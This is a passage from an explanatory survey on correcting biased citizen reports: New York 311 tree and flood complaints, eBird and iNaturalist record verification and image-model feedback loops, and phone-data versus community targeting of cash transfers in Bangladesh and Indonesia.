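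Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020, provided by the city's parks department. Their regression allowed for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and the risk that an inspector had assigned to it. The estimated average waits differed by a factor of about two between Manhattan and Queens:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
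| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots in a sewer or pavement | 111 days | 221 days |

The number of reported problems per tree would have been a poor guide to these differences, because it was slightly lower in tracts where people reported faster.

Storms offer a way to check the model, because the time of the damage is known. When Tropical Storm Isaias hit on 4 August 2020, the department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers compared the actual waits with those their model predicted. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted wait, the groups' average predicted and actual waits had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore good enough to compare kinds of incident and neighbourhoods, but are of little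 use for working out when a particular tree fell.

The main weakness is the assumption that reports are independent. One angry resident who calls five times would look like five witnesses, so the department supplied anonymised caller details that let the researchers remove many repeats. Missing reports are harder to correct for. People may not report a tree that already carries an official mark, and the method then underestimates how readily they report a new problem. The researchers allowed for this by adding a class of incidents that can produce only one report. In their main model, about two thirds of incidents fall into this class, so the estimated rates depend heavily on the remaining third.

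The method suits trees better than floods. A dangerous branch can stay in place for days and collect reports, but a flooded street may drain within hours. In the Ida data, 96.5% of locations had at most one report, which leaves very few duplicates to count. Where both methods produce a reporting rate for the same tract, the rates agree only weakly.

The city took about 2 days to resolve the most dangerous tree problems in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, counting from the estimated time they occurred. Liu and colleagues propose ranking jobs by when the damage probably occurred instead of when someone first called, and sending more unprompted inspections to areas that report slowly. The parks department was considering both changes.

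### Inspections that nobody requested

A city can also learn reporting rates by inspecting conditions itself. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combine 9.6 million 311 reports from 2021 to 2023, covering 139 types of problem, with about 1 million ratings by government inspectors. The ratings cover only five types: street surfaces, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints.

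Inspections can be used to estimate reporting rates only if complaints didn't prompt them. Suppose inspectors visited only buildings whose residents had complained about rats. Every infested building in their records would have a complaint, so the reporting rate would appear to be 100% in every neighbourhood. The inspection ratings would miss the same infestations as the complaints they were supposed to correct.

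Rodent inspectors make some visits in response to complaints and others block by block on a schedule, but the city's data don't distinguish the two. Because scheduled visits cluster on the same blocks, Balachandar and colleagues kept a rodent inspection only if its tract had at least a typical number of inspections that week. This rule is reasonable, though inspections prompted by a burst of complaints in one tract could also pass it. The other four types of inspection aren't prompted by complaints, so they needed no filter.

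The researchers then trained a graph neural network, a type of neural network that passes information between connected points, here neighbouring tracts. It represents each tract as a list of 50 numbers and each type of problem as another 50. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted rating. A second equation turns the condition of the tract into the chance of a report:

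P(report) = logistic(α × rating + θ₁X₁ + … + θ₆X₆)

The X values again describe the residents. Where inspectors have rated a place, the software uses the actual rating and can learn how reporting depends on demographics. Elsewhere it uses the predicted rating. For the 134 types that inspectors don't rate, it uses the average reporting pattern of the other five. Inspectors don't rate floods, so a flood estimate from this model would rest on the assumption that people report floods much as they report potholes, rats and bad restaurants.

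*Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such borrowing can work. Its method learns one part of reporting behaviour that all event types share and another part specific to each. The method reduced the error in reconstructed event counts by up to about a third compared with other methods. It was tested on parking violations and unsanitary conditions in Manhattan and abandoned properties in Newark, but not on floods.

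Balachandar and colleagues tested their network on the six months after each training period, by comparing its predicted ratings with the inspectors':

| Training data | Correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.10 |
| Ratings only | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.53 |

The gain over using reports alone is large, and almost all of it comes from the ratings. Adding 9.6 million reports to the ratings raised the correlation by only 0.01.

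Reports helped more when inspections were scarce, but only for rodents, one of the five types. As the researchers removed more of the rodent ratings, the model trained on ratings alone fell towards random guessing, while the combined model kept much of its accuracy. For streets, parks, food businesses and consumer complaints, the reports-only predictions had a correlation of 0.1 or less with the inspectors' ratings, so even a large number of these reports can't replace missing inspections.

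A city would therefore benefit from combining inspections with residents' reports when it has few inspections and the reports follow actual conditions. It needs some inspections to check whether the reports do. For street flooding, this dataset has no equivalent of New York's block-by-block rodent inspections, so it can't show whether flood reports resemble rodent reports or pothole reports in this respect.

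### Reports of floods that did not happen

Agostini and colleagues' model treats any tract with a flood report as certainly flooded. They took this assumption from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some cases are marked as positive and the rest are unmarked. The assumption still needs checking, since a caller may give the wrong address or report water from a burst main.

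Suppose a tract has a 10% chance of having flooded, based on its neighbours, residents report half of all floods, and 2% of dry tracts produce a false report. By Bayes' rule, a tract with a report then has a 74% chance of having flooded, but the model would assign it 100%. Even a low false report rate can produce many false reports across the city because most tracts stay dry. If 2,000 tracts had been dry in the first hours of Ida and 2% of them had sent a false report, 40 of the 177 tracts with reports would have been dry. Treating a dry tract as flooded could also raise a neighbour's estimated chance of flooding from 30% to about 44%.

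False reports hardly affect the interpretation of silence. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of flooding and a reporting rate of 10%, adding a false report rate of 2% changes the chance after silence by less than one percentage point. Assuming that no reports are false therefore distorts the estimate for a silent tract mainly through reports from neighbouring tracts, rather than through the tract's own record.

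The rate of false flood reports in New York is unknown and depends on what counts as a flood. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to find images with more than a foot of standing water, and did not count ponding or small puddles as floods. By that definition, a resident's accurate report of eight inches of water at a crossing would be false. The evidence on rodent complaints is more direct. Balachandar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Casey, Wilson and Yokum in Washington, D.C., in which complaints did not accurately predict what inspectors found. False complaints, missing complaints or both could explain that result.

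Instead of assuming that no reports are false, a modeller could use a small false report rate, estimated from inspections of places where people reported floods. This adds one more unknown, which reports alone can't determine any better than they determine the others.

### Demographics as a correction

Adjusting for demographics means that the same silence counts differently in different neighbourhoods. In a tract with many white homeowners, the model of Agostini and colleagues treats it as a fairly good sign that the street is dry. In a tract with few, it treats silence as nearly uninformative. This is defensible if the estimated reporting rates are right, but the studies disagree about which residents report more:

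| Study | Reports about | More white residents | Higher incomes | More renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Street trees | more reporting | more | more |
| Agostini and colleagues | Floods in three storms | more | more | less |
| Franchi and colleagues | Floods in one storm | more | more | not tested |
| Balachandar and colleagues, one factor at a time | Five rated types | more | more | more |
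| Balachandar and colleagues, all factors together | Five rated types | less | less | more |
| Qin, Jia and Farzan (2026), in *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data* | Floods, 2020–2024 | less | no clear link | more |

Some of the disagreement is expected because White residents, high incomes and university degrees occur together in New York. A factor can therefore seem to increase reporting when it is the only one in a model, and to reduce reporting once the others are added. This happened to race and income in the work of Balachandar and colleagues. A model with all the factors may still predict reporting well, but its separate coefficients should not be interpreted as causes.

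The two flood studies find opposite results for race and renting, but a more important difference is how they model flood risk. Qin and colleagues let the risk of each street segment depend on rain, tides, elevation and distance to water. This removes much of the earlier model's confounding between high flood risk and diligent reporting. That confounding makes the earlier model's findings less secure, particularly those on homeowners, many of whom live in less dense parts of the city with larger tracts. The earlier model may have overestimated how diligently people in these areas report floods.

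Qin and colleagues also compared their predictions with readings from flood sensors that a project called FloodNet has installed above New York streets, a check that the Ida test lacked. The model that separates floods from reporting, trained only on residents' reports, had an AUC of 0.852 for floods that the sensors detected, compared with 0.608 for a similar network without this separation. This is the best evidence so far that modelling the reporting process helps to find actual floods. The scores aren't comparable with those for Ida, because they cover both wet and dry days, and it is easier to predict which days bring floods than which tracts flood in one storm. The researchers did not test the model without the demographic terms, so it is unclear how much those terms contributed.

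Sensors also miss some floods. A model trained only on sensor readings had an AUC of 0.931 for floods that sensors detected but 0.489, no better than guessing, for floods that residents reported. FloodNet was designed partly to monitor coastal flooding, and its sensors are at fixed sites, so they detect a different set of floods than residents report.

Franchi and colleagues used dashboard cameras instead. They had the AI model classify 926,212 images from vehicles driving through the city during the storm of 29 September 2023, and estimated each tract's flood risk from the results. About 1 million people lived in tracts with high estimated risk, and 433,079 of them were in tracts with no flood reports to 311. After adjusting for estimated risk, they still found that reports were more likely to come from tracts with more white and Asian residents, fewer Hispanic residents and higher incomes.

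This supports the view that underreporting is unequal, though the images are an imperfect record of the flood. When people checked samples, they found flooding in 66% of the images classified as flooded and in 3 of 500 classified as not flooded. Because nearly all images were in the second group, that small share suggests that the classifier missed more flooded images than it found. If errors in the estimated risk vary with demographics, some of the remaining differences in reporting may reflect differences in flooding.

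The case for letting reporting rates vary is therefore stronger than the case for any particular demographic formula. A formula fitted to past storms can also become outdated, because residents' readiness to complain can change, as it did around the landfill. An agency could reasonably inspect a neighbourhood because its estimated reporting rate is low, but a low rate does not prove that a neighbourhood with no reports flooded.

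Inspecting tracts with no flood reports would also improve the estimates, provided that inspectors record the visits that find no flooding. Agostini and colleagues' model can't yet use a finding that such a tract was dry, and they list this among the extensions that matter to officials. If the city chose some of these visits at random after each storm, it could measure the reporting rate directly, without assumptions about neighbours or demographics. The 311 data doesn't include residents who looked outside and saw a dry street, whereas many birdwatchers log how long they searched as well as what they found.

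## Observers, local experts and image models in eBird and iNaturalist

eBird and iNaturalist both let volunteers record wildlife and ask other people to check the records. eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects lists of birds together with details of the search. iNaturalist collects observations of any wild organism, mostly as photographs, and had over 270 million by September 2025, according to Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. Its image model suggests a name for each photograph, and the names that users settle on train the next version of the model.

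### From a checklist to an accepted record

An eBird report begins as a checklist of the birds seen on one outing. Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research in the digital age, lists the checklist's six main fields: who, where, when, which species, how many, and effort (how the observer searched).

The first check is a filter, which holds the highest count expected for each species in a region at each time of year. In eBird's example from Lubbock County, Texas, the filter flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, or of more than 50 horned larks in June. The limit is zero for common ravens all year and for barn swallows in winter, so the filter flags every report of them in those periods. Volunteers who know the local birds set the limits, and in some regions revise them weekly. They can also allow for who is reporting. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies explains that they might tighten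 the limit for red-headed woodpeckers during a public bird count, because many beginners mistake the more common red-bellied woodpecker for this species.

A flagged record stays hidden from the public until a volunteer reviewer has looked at the observer's notes, photographs or recordings. The reviewer then accepts the record or leaves it unconfirmed, but can't change what the observer wrote. Reviewers demand more evidence for rarer birds, because the same description leaves more doubt when the sighting was unlikely. Whenever volunteers revise a region's filter, eBird checks all of that region's old records against the new version.

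The filter can't catch a bird misidentified as a species that is expected in the area. If someone in Lubbock County records a common raven as a Chihuahuan raven, the filter accepts the report, but it always flags the opposite mistake. The remaining errors therefore tend to favour species that the local experts already expect. If the observer took a photograph, other users who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report that it is wrongly named. The flags may also discourage accurate reports, since some observers lower a high count when they see the warning, although eBird asks them not to.

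### Searches that found nothing

Observers can mark a checklist as complete, meaning it includes every species they could identify. A species' absence from a complete checklist is evidence that it was not present, and the recorded effort shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain warbler lives in a wood. If it does, an observer finds it on 60% of one-hour visits. If the chance of finding it stays the same for each minute that it remains unfound, the observer finds it on only 14% of ten-minute visits.

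| Complete lists without the warbler | Chance that it lives there |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One ten-minute list | 46% |
| One one-hour list | 29% |
| Three one-hour lists from independent visits | 6% |

Analysts can estimate the 60% by counting how many complete lists include the bird in places where it is known to live. They cannot make such a direct estimate from New York's flood complaints.

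Accounting for effort also keeps popular places from seeming richer in birds than they are. If the warbler is on 20 of 200 lists from a city park and 5 of 10 lists from a remote wood, the park has four times as many records. But the bird is on only 10% of the park's lists, compared with 50% of the wood's.

eBird lets people watch birds where, when and for as long as they like. *Taking a 'Big Data' approach to data quality in a citizen science project* describes the consequence for analysts, who must model these differences after collection because no protocol removed them beforehand. A distribution model relates the presence of a species on a list to the habitat, the season, the time of day and the length of the search. Analysts can then use it to predict what the same standard search would find in every part of a region, including parts without any lists. The location has to be precise for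 this to work, so eBird keeps lists that cover more than 50 miles out of its public data and prefers lists of less than 3 miles.

Complete lists don't correct for where people choose to go. Suppose 80 of a region's 100 lists come from nature reserves and 20 from farmland, although farmland covers 90% of the region. If the warbler is on half of the reserve lists and a tenth of the farmland lists, it appears on 42% of all lists. Weighting the two habitats by area gives 14%. A distribution model makes this kind of adjustment, but only for differences its inputs describe. If birdwatchers on farmland keep to lanes with old hedges, and the model has no data on hedges, it will overestimate the number of warblers in open fields.

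Which species appear on a complete list also depends on the observer's knowledge. A beginner who can't recognise the warbler's song can leave the bird off a list and honestly mark it complete, so a model that ignores skill will treat some of these lists as stronger evidence of absence than they are.

### From a photograph to a training label

On iNaturalist, a user uploads a photograph with its date and place. An image model scores how well the photograph matches each species it has learned, and a second model, the geomodel, estimates how likely each species is at that location. The software combines the two scores into a list of suggestions, as Wanigasinghe and colleagues describe. The user can choose one or enter another name, and other users then add their own identifications.

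A record becomes "Research Grade" when it has at least two identifications and more than two thirds of them agree on the species. It also needs basic details such as a date and a place. *RealBirdID* (2026) mentions that a record can also qualify if the community agrees that the photograph doesn't allow a more exact identification. Such a record might be identified only to genus, for example.

iNaturalist releases a new image model every month or two. A species or other group enters the model once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations, according to loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*. The version released in January 2026 covered 112,613 of these groups, compared with about 13,000 in the first model of 2017, the figure given in iNaturalist's *We're now modeling over 80,000 taxa! A conversation with Alex Shepard*. iNaturalist (2026)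 released another version in July.

iNaturalist's Research Grade rule gives a specialist's identification the same weight as a beginner's. In *Identification quality experiment update*, iNaturalist staff called the threshold "pretty naive" and considered giving more weight to people with a good track record. They worried that users would start competing for reputation, or would no longer understand why one observation qualified and another didn't. A few people could also come to decide most outcomes, and *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) lists dominance by an elite among the weaknesses of existing systems for judging contributors.

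### Estimating skill without an answer key

To weight people by accuracy, we need to know how often each of them is right, but most photographs have no answer key. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979. Their method works as follows:

1. Guess the true name for every photograph, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate how often each person makes each kind of error.
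3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each name for every photograph.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Take two similar species, A and B, that are equally common. An expert, who is right 95% of the time, identifies a photograph as A. Two beginners, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. Majority vote gives B. If the three made their judgments independently, the odds of A are

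0.95/0.05 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 = 19 × 4/9 = 8.4

so the probability of A is 8.4/9.4, or about 89%. It would take eight such beginners to outweigh the expert. On iNaturalist, a vote of two to one isn't enough for Research Grade. But if a third beginner also said B, the photograph would become Research Grade under that name, although the probability of A would still be 85%.

This calculation uses the three accuracies, which the Dawid–Skene method has to discover from the votes. It can do so because the beginners agree with each other on only 52% of photographs, while each agrees with the expert on 59%. If everyone does better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these figures. With a very large number of photographs, the estimates change like this:

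| Estimate | Expert's accuracy | Each beginner's accuracy | Probability of A for the disputed photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from majority vote | 83% | 76% | 33% |
| Fifth | 79% | 65% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 60% | 89% |

The majority vote was a poor starting point, so the method needs many rounds to correct it. With only a few photographs per person, the final estimates would also be much less exact.

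The example assumes that people are equally accurate on both species. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true species, because somebody may always recognise A but often mistake B for it. The method ignores differences in difficulty between photographs, so it can underrate a specialist who takes on the difficult ones. Item response models, developed for school and university tests, estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty together.

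*Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies item response models to Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which 28,000 users made 10.8 million classifications of camera-trap images from Tanzania. Users who were unsure of a species tended to choose "nothing here" instead of guessing. A simple vote would count that answer as evidence of an empty image, though it may only mean that the animal was hard to identify. Analysts can check the estimates of users' abilities against the project's gold standard dataset.

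### When a suggestion counts as agreement

All these methods need people's errors to be independent. On iNaturalist, the first user may accept the model's suggestion, and the second may agree because the name is already there. If both would have accepted any plausible name, their identifications add no evidence, yet the record has two matching identifications and can become Research Grade.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a pair of similar species. Two people who each identified the photograph without help, also with 80% accuracy, would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. If they merely accepted the model's suggestion, the chance that it is correct would stay at 80%. If a user compares the photograph with the alternatives, and accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises the chance from 80% to 88%.

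The Dawid–Skene method can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, suppose both beginners always accept the model's suggestion, and the model is right 60% of the time. The beginners now agree on every photograph, so they always form the majority. The method therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 59%.

The mistaken names can then become training data. Out of 1,000 unchecked photographs, the model in this example would mislabel 200, and the next model would learn those labels as correct. If developers tested the new model on similar records, it would score higher for repeating the errors. Other platforms face the same risk. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) explains that users of Pl@ntNet, a plant identification service, also confirm or replace a model's prediction, and that their combined votes train the model.

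There is some direct evidence that users confirm the model's mistakes. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that the model typically suggests European or North American species for molluscs photographed in Brazil, and that some users validate these errors. It doesn't report how often users do so. The geomodel should make suggestions from the wrong continent less common.

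*Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (Bürger and Chory, 2024) shows how hard the effect is to measure. It examined 105,218 Research Grade records of Indian paintbrushes, a group of about 200 similar plant species. The first identification matched the final one in 53.3% of cases when the user had used the image model, and in 48.5% when they had not. Records that started with a suggestion also reached Research Grade sooner, after a median of 3.5 days compared with nearly 8 for other records.

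This could mean that the model helps people choose the right name. But if a second user accepts the same wrong suggestion, that name becomes the final one and the first identification counts as correct. Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final names, so their data can't separate the two explanations. The final name differed from the first in nearly half of the cases, though, so later users did not accept every first identification.

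This feedback affects rare species most. Koch, Hogeweg and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability bias in citizen science photographs*, point out that people report hard-to-recognise species less often, which leaves fewer images of them for training the model. Idaho's *Castilleja christii* grows in a single population, and users often identify it as a more common relative. Only 10 of its 31 iNaturalist records since 2021 had reached Research Grade when Bürger and Chory wrote. A species with so few records may not reach the threshold of about 60 observations for inclusion in the model, and until it is included, the model can suggest only other names for it.

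iNaturalist already has part of the data needed to limit this loop. Bürger and Chory could retrieve whether the first identification of each record came from the image model. Developers could therefore count the suggestion and any uncritical acceptance of it as one source, and require a separate identification before using the record for training. They would still have to judge whether the second person looked at the photograph or only at the existing name. Bürger and Chory suggest another use for experts, who could mark the part of the plant that distinguishes two species. For one commonly confused pair it is the position of the stigma, the part of the flower that receives pollen.

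### How accurate the image model is

iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024) gives an average accuracy of 90.7%, measured on Research Grade records that the model had not seen in training. iNaturalist tested the January 2026 model in the same way, with 1,000 random records from each broad group of organisms. These tests compare the model with the community's names rather than with an expert standard, as a staff explanation in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* makes clear.

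Research Grade records also favour photographs that people could identify. *RealBirdID* collected 5,300 bird photographs from iNaturalist that the community could identify only to genus or a broader group, and where a commenter had explained why. A test on Research Grade records includes few photographs like these, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise when a species name isn't justified.

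Wanigasinghe and colleagues ran a harder test in Alberta, Canada. Experts surveyed 54 plots of 0.8 square metres and marked individual plants for another team to photograph, so the photographers couldn't choose only the easiest specimens. The experts also took specimens to a laboratory, where they refined about 11% of their field identifications. The first suggestion from iNaturalist's model was correct for 66.5% of the resulting 5,291 images, which covered 119 species. The test dates from August 2024, so it doesn't cover models released since.

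Flora Incognita, an app whose model is trained only on images that experts have identified, was correct 79.2% of the time. This excludes 209 images for which the app was not confident enough to give a suggestion. Counting them as failures would lower the figure to about 76%. Cleaner labels could explain the gap between the two apps, but the apps also differ in design and in how they use location. Neither reached the 90% to 95% accuracy that the researchers took as the standard for expert surveys.

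Identifying a plant from a single image is also harder than identifying it in the field, where a botanist can turn it over. When the researchers combined the scores from several views of the same plant, iNaturalist's accuracy improved by 6%. At the time of the study, the app analysed each photograph separately.

### How accurate the records are

A record can be more accurate than the model's first suggestion, because other users have had a chance to correct it. iNaturalist has measured the accuracy of its records by asking experienced users to check random samples. To qualify as a validator for a species, a user must have been the first to suggest its name on at least three records where the community later agreed. Since May 2024, iNaturalist has looked for validators who have this experience in the same country as the record, according to its *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway*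 (2024).

| Test | Research Grade records found correct |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist, February 2024 | 97% |
| iNaturalist, May 2024 | 95% |
| iNaturalist, December 2025 | 91% |
| Independent experts, Western Australian plants | 97% |

In the December 2025 experiment, which sampled 10,000 records of all grades, validators found 76 Research Grade records incorrect, or about 1%. Another 8% counted as uncertain, mainly because no qualified validator reviewed them in time, so the fall to 91% doesn't mean that errors increased. iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before. Among the records with a clear verdict, around 98.5% were correct, though the unreviewed ones could include more difficult species.

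Records that haven't reached Research Grade are less reliable. In the February 2024 experiment, iNaturalist (2024) found that 79% of the records still waiting for confirmation were correct. So the agreement rule separates more reliable records from less reliable ones, even though some of the agreement isn't independent.

These checks are not fully independent either. Validators could see the existing names, and some received records that they had already identified. iNaturalist told them to skip a record if they stood by their earlier identification. Validators also qualified by having agreed with the community in the past, so a mistake that most experienced users share would go unnoticed.

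The Western Australian study is a better test in this respect because its organisers recruited 50 plant experts to check the records. According to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*, the records came from three national parks in a region with many plants found nowhere else. The experts found that 97% of Research Grade records and 88% of the others were correct, and 83% of the errors were at least in the right genus. Such errors matter little for a map of the genus, but they can cause a rare species to be recorded as a common one.

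Averages from random samples also depend mostly on common species, which are easier to identify. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion of another iNaturalist experiment in early 2026, users note that accuracy was highest for species with more than 100,000 records and lowest for those with 100 or fewer. Recent records were less accurate than older ones, perhaps because fewer people had had time to check them.

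The blog where loarie announced the January model also gives a pooled estimate for rare North American insects, defined in the earlier experiments as those with fewer than 100 records. It puts the share of their Research Grade records that were correct at only 76% (interval 64% to 85%). This estimate is based on 74 of the more than 18,600 Research Grade records checked in all the experiments up to December 2025. A random sample of all wildlife contains very few rare insects, so iNaturalist has suggested a separate experiment that selects rare species.

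## Neighbours' knowledge and a phone-data model in Bangladesh

No expert can say which households are poor without first choosing a definition of poverty. GiveDirectly faced this problem in southern Bangladesh in 2023, when it planned to give $300 each to about 22,000 of 106,000 households. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to find the poorest households: a score based on a household survey, a ranking by neighbours, and a machine-learning model trained on mobile phone records.

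### Three ways to rank households

Economists call the survey score a proxy means test. An interviewer asks about things that are easy to verify, such as the number of rooms, the roof material and the animals the family owns. A formula then converts the answers into a prediction of what the household spends per person. The researchers fitted their formula to 45 characteristics, using a form of regression that drops uninformative variables. They consider it a best case because they kept even questions that a household could easily answer falsely to look poorer.

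For the community ranking, 12 to 25 residents met in each neighbourhood, or in each part of a larger one. They arranged cards naming 50 to 100 households along a string in order of socio-economic status. The organisers followed a procedure that BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, uses for its own programmes. They announced beforehand that the 20% of households ranked poorest would receive a payment of about $9.

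The phone model used records of when people called or texted, whom they contacted, which mast they connected to, how much data they used and how they topped up their credit. Software at the phone companies reduced these records to 1,578 statistics per subscriber, which the model used to predict household spending by combining many small decision trees. The average top-up was the statistic most closely related to spending. About 6% of households had no usable phone data and went to the end of the queue. GiveDirectly used this method to allocate the $300 payments.

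The ground truth was a survey that recorded the consumption of 5,006 households in detail. The researchers trained the two models on three quarters of these households, tested all the methods on the remaining quarter, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

### How many poor households each method found

The target was the poorest 21% of households by consumption per person:

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Rank correlation with consumption | AUC |
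|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score | 52% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Phone model | 32% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Community ranking | 26% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Among 1,000 households, 210 would be poor by this definition. If a programme paid 210 households, it would reach about 109 of the poor ones using the survey score, 67 using the phone model, 55 using the community's selection and 44 using a lottery. All the methods make many mistakes, partly because the study area is small and most people there have similar living standards, which makes the poorest harder to pick out.

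The comparison favours the survey score. Its inputs came from the same interviews as the consumption data, so a miscounted household member would distort both in the same direction. The community meetings took place in November 2023, eight months after those interviews, and some households' circumstances had probably changed by then. Both models were also trained to predict consumption, while the residents were asked about socio-economic status. These differences could explain part of the gap between 52% and 26%, though hardly all of it.

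The phone model's lead over the community is less secure, because each meeting ranks only its own neighbourhood and can't show whether another is poorer. When the researchers instead looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, the phone model identified 28% of them and the community 26%, while the survey score still identified 43%.

### When a less accurate method does more good

Money spent on finding poor households can't go to them. In Bangladesh, a short survey cost about $1.25 per household and the community meetings $2.33. Applying the phone model to one more household cost almost nothing. Both models also had to be trained on the consumption survey, which cost $46,600.

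Aiken and colleagues modelled a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. Screening with the survey score would leave $229 for each recipient, and screening with the phone model would leave $236. To weigh accuracy against payment size, they assumed that a household with consumption c has a utility of −1/(2c²), so an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. By this measure, the survey score achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect, costless targeting. The phone model achieved 45.1%, the community ranking 38.8% and a lottery 32.6%.

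The survey score loses its advantage when the budget is small for the number of households to screen. If a government has $5 per household and a survey costs $4, only a fifth of the money is left for payments. This table gives the budget per household screened below which the phone model does more good:

| | Survey costs $1.25 per household | Survey costs $4 per household |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as in Bangladesh | $4 | $15 |
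| Accuracy as in Togo | $31 | $51 |

The $4 figure is the median in earlier research, so costs in Bangladesh were unusually low. The phone model is the better choice only when a survey would use more than about a quarter of the budget, if the model is as accurate as it was in Bangladesh, but it is better even when a survey would use less than a tenth if it is as accurate as it was in Togo.

The Togo figures come from a programme that GiveDirectly ran with the government during the pandemic. It had about the same budget but screened 207,000 households. The phone model found 50% of the poorest 29%, compared with 63% for the survey score. After costs, the phone model achieved 68.1% of the possible benefit and the survey score 65.7%. Phone data may have looked better in Togo partly because the analysis left out households without a matching phone number. Nobody had collected community rankings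 there, so the check covers only the phone model and the survey score.

The researchers then applied these thresholds to cash assistance budgets in 95 countries. The survey score was the better choice in 66 of them. The phone model was better in 10 countries on either set of assumptions, and in another 19 only if it worked as well as it did in Togo. The estimate that it would suit up to 30% of countries' programmes therefore assumes performance like Togo's, and without that assumption the share is about 10%.

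Even this range depends on how often a government repeats its survey, because the calculation assumes that each survey is used for only one round of payments. Using a survey for several years would spread its cost, although earlier research found that a survey score loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing the phone model, according to slides on the study by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues. GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) gives a set-up time of 6 to 18 months for phone-based systems, compared with 4 to 6 months for the organisation's usual programmes. In Malawi, GiveDirectly enrolled 35% of recipients through phone data and the rest in person, which halved the cost of identifying and enrolling each additional person.

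### Whether the community is wrong

A community may disagree with the consumption data because it lacks information, ranked households carelessly, or defines poverty differently. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tried to separate these explanations with an experiment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned each neighbourhood to selection by survey score, by community meeting, or by a hybrid in which officials surveyed only the households that the meeting had ranked lowest. Selected households received about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

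When poverty is judged by consumption, the meetings and the hybrid misclassified a tenth more households than the survey score did, a difference of about 3 percentage points. This gap is much smaller than the one in Bangladesh. Among the very poorest households, the meetings and the hybrid did at least as well as the survey score.

Fatigue caused some of the meetings' errors. The organisers presented the households in random order, and a meeting took an hour and forty minutes on average. Residents ranked the first households more accurately than the survey score did, but their accuracy fell as the meeting went on. Shorter meetings about fewer households could reduce this problem.

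Other disagreements followed a pattern. Among households with the same consumption, residents considered widowed ones poorer, and they generally gave more weight to a family's capacity to earn. This makes sense if people care about next year as well as this month, since a widow may be funding her spending from savings or help from relatives. Residents' rankings also matched households' assessments of their own welfare better than the survey score did. Alatas and colleagues conclude that a different idea of poverty explains most of the gap in Indonesia.

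A broader idea of poverty explains much less in Bangladesh. The meetings there also favoured widowed people, who were about 12 percentage points more likely to be selected than others with similar consumption and circumstances. But the community ranking had a correlation of only 0.20 with households' views of their own wealth, compared with 0.44 for the survey score. If the meetings had mainly applied a broader idea of poverty that the households shared, the ranking should have matched those views more closely.

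The meetings may also have lost some of what residents knew. In the household survey, interviewers privately asked people to rate the wealth of eight neighbouring households. The neighbours' average ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with consumption, as high as the phone model's and higher than the 0.15 from the meetings.

A programme should count the preference for widows as an error if its only aim is to reach households with low consumption, but it need not if it also aims to protect people from future hardship. The choice between these aims cannot be settled with a consumption survey.

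People may accept a less accurate method more readily if they took part in it. In Indonesia, the meetings led to 60% fewer complaints than the survey score. In Bangladesh, 79% of respondents considered the community's selection fair, compared with 45% for the phone model's. The Bangladesh comparison is weak because the organisers explained the meetings but said almost nothing about the phone model, and the two payments differed in size and timing. Most of the sample answers about the phone method that Blumenstock and colleagues show amount to "I don't know", and one respondent thought the neighbourhood meeting had held a lottery. Community selection isn't always more popular. Aiken and colleagues cite an experiment in Niger where people were more likely to see the survey score as legitimate.

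### Favouritism by local elites

Local leaders could use a community ranking to direct money to their relatives. To test this, Alatas and colleagues opened half of the meetings to everyone and restricted the other half to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head, such as teachers and religious leaders. Both kinds of meeting had the same error rate. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get onto the list through a meeting than through the survey score, whatever their income.

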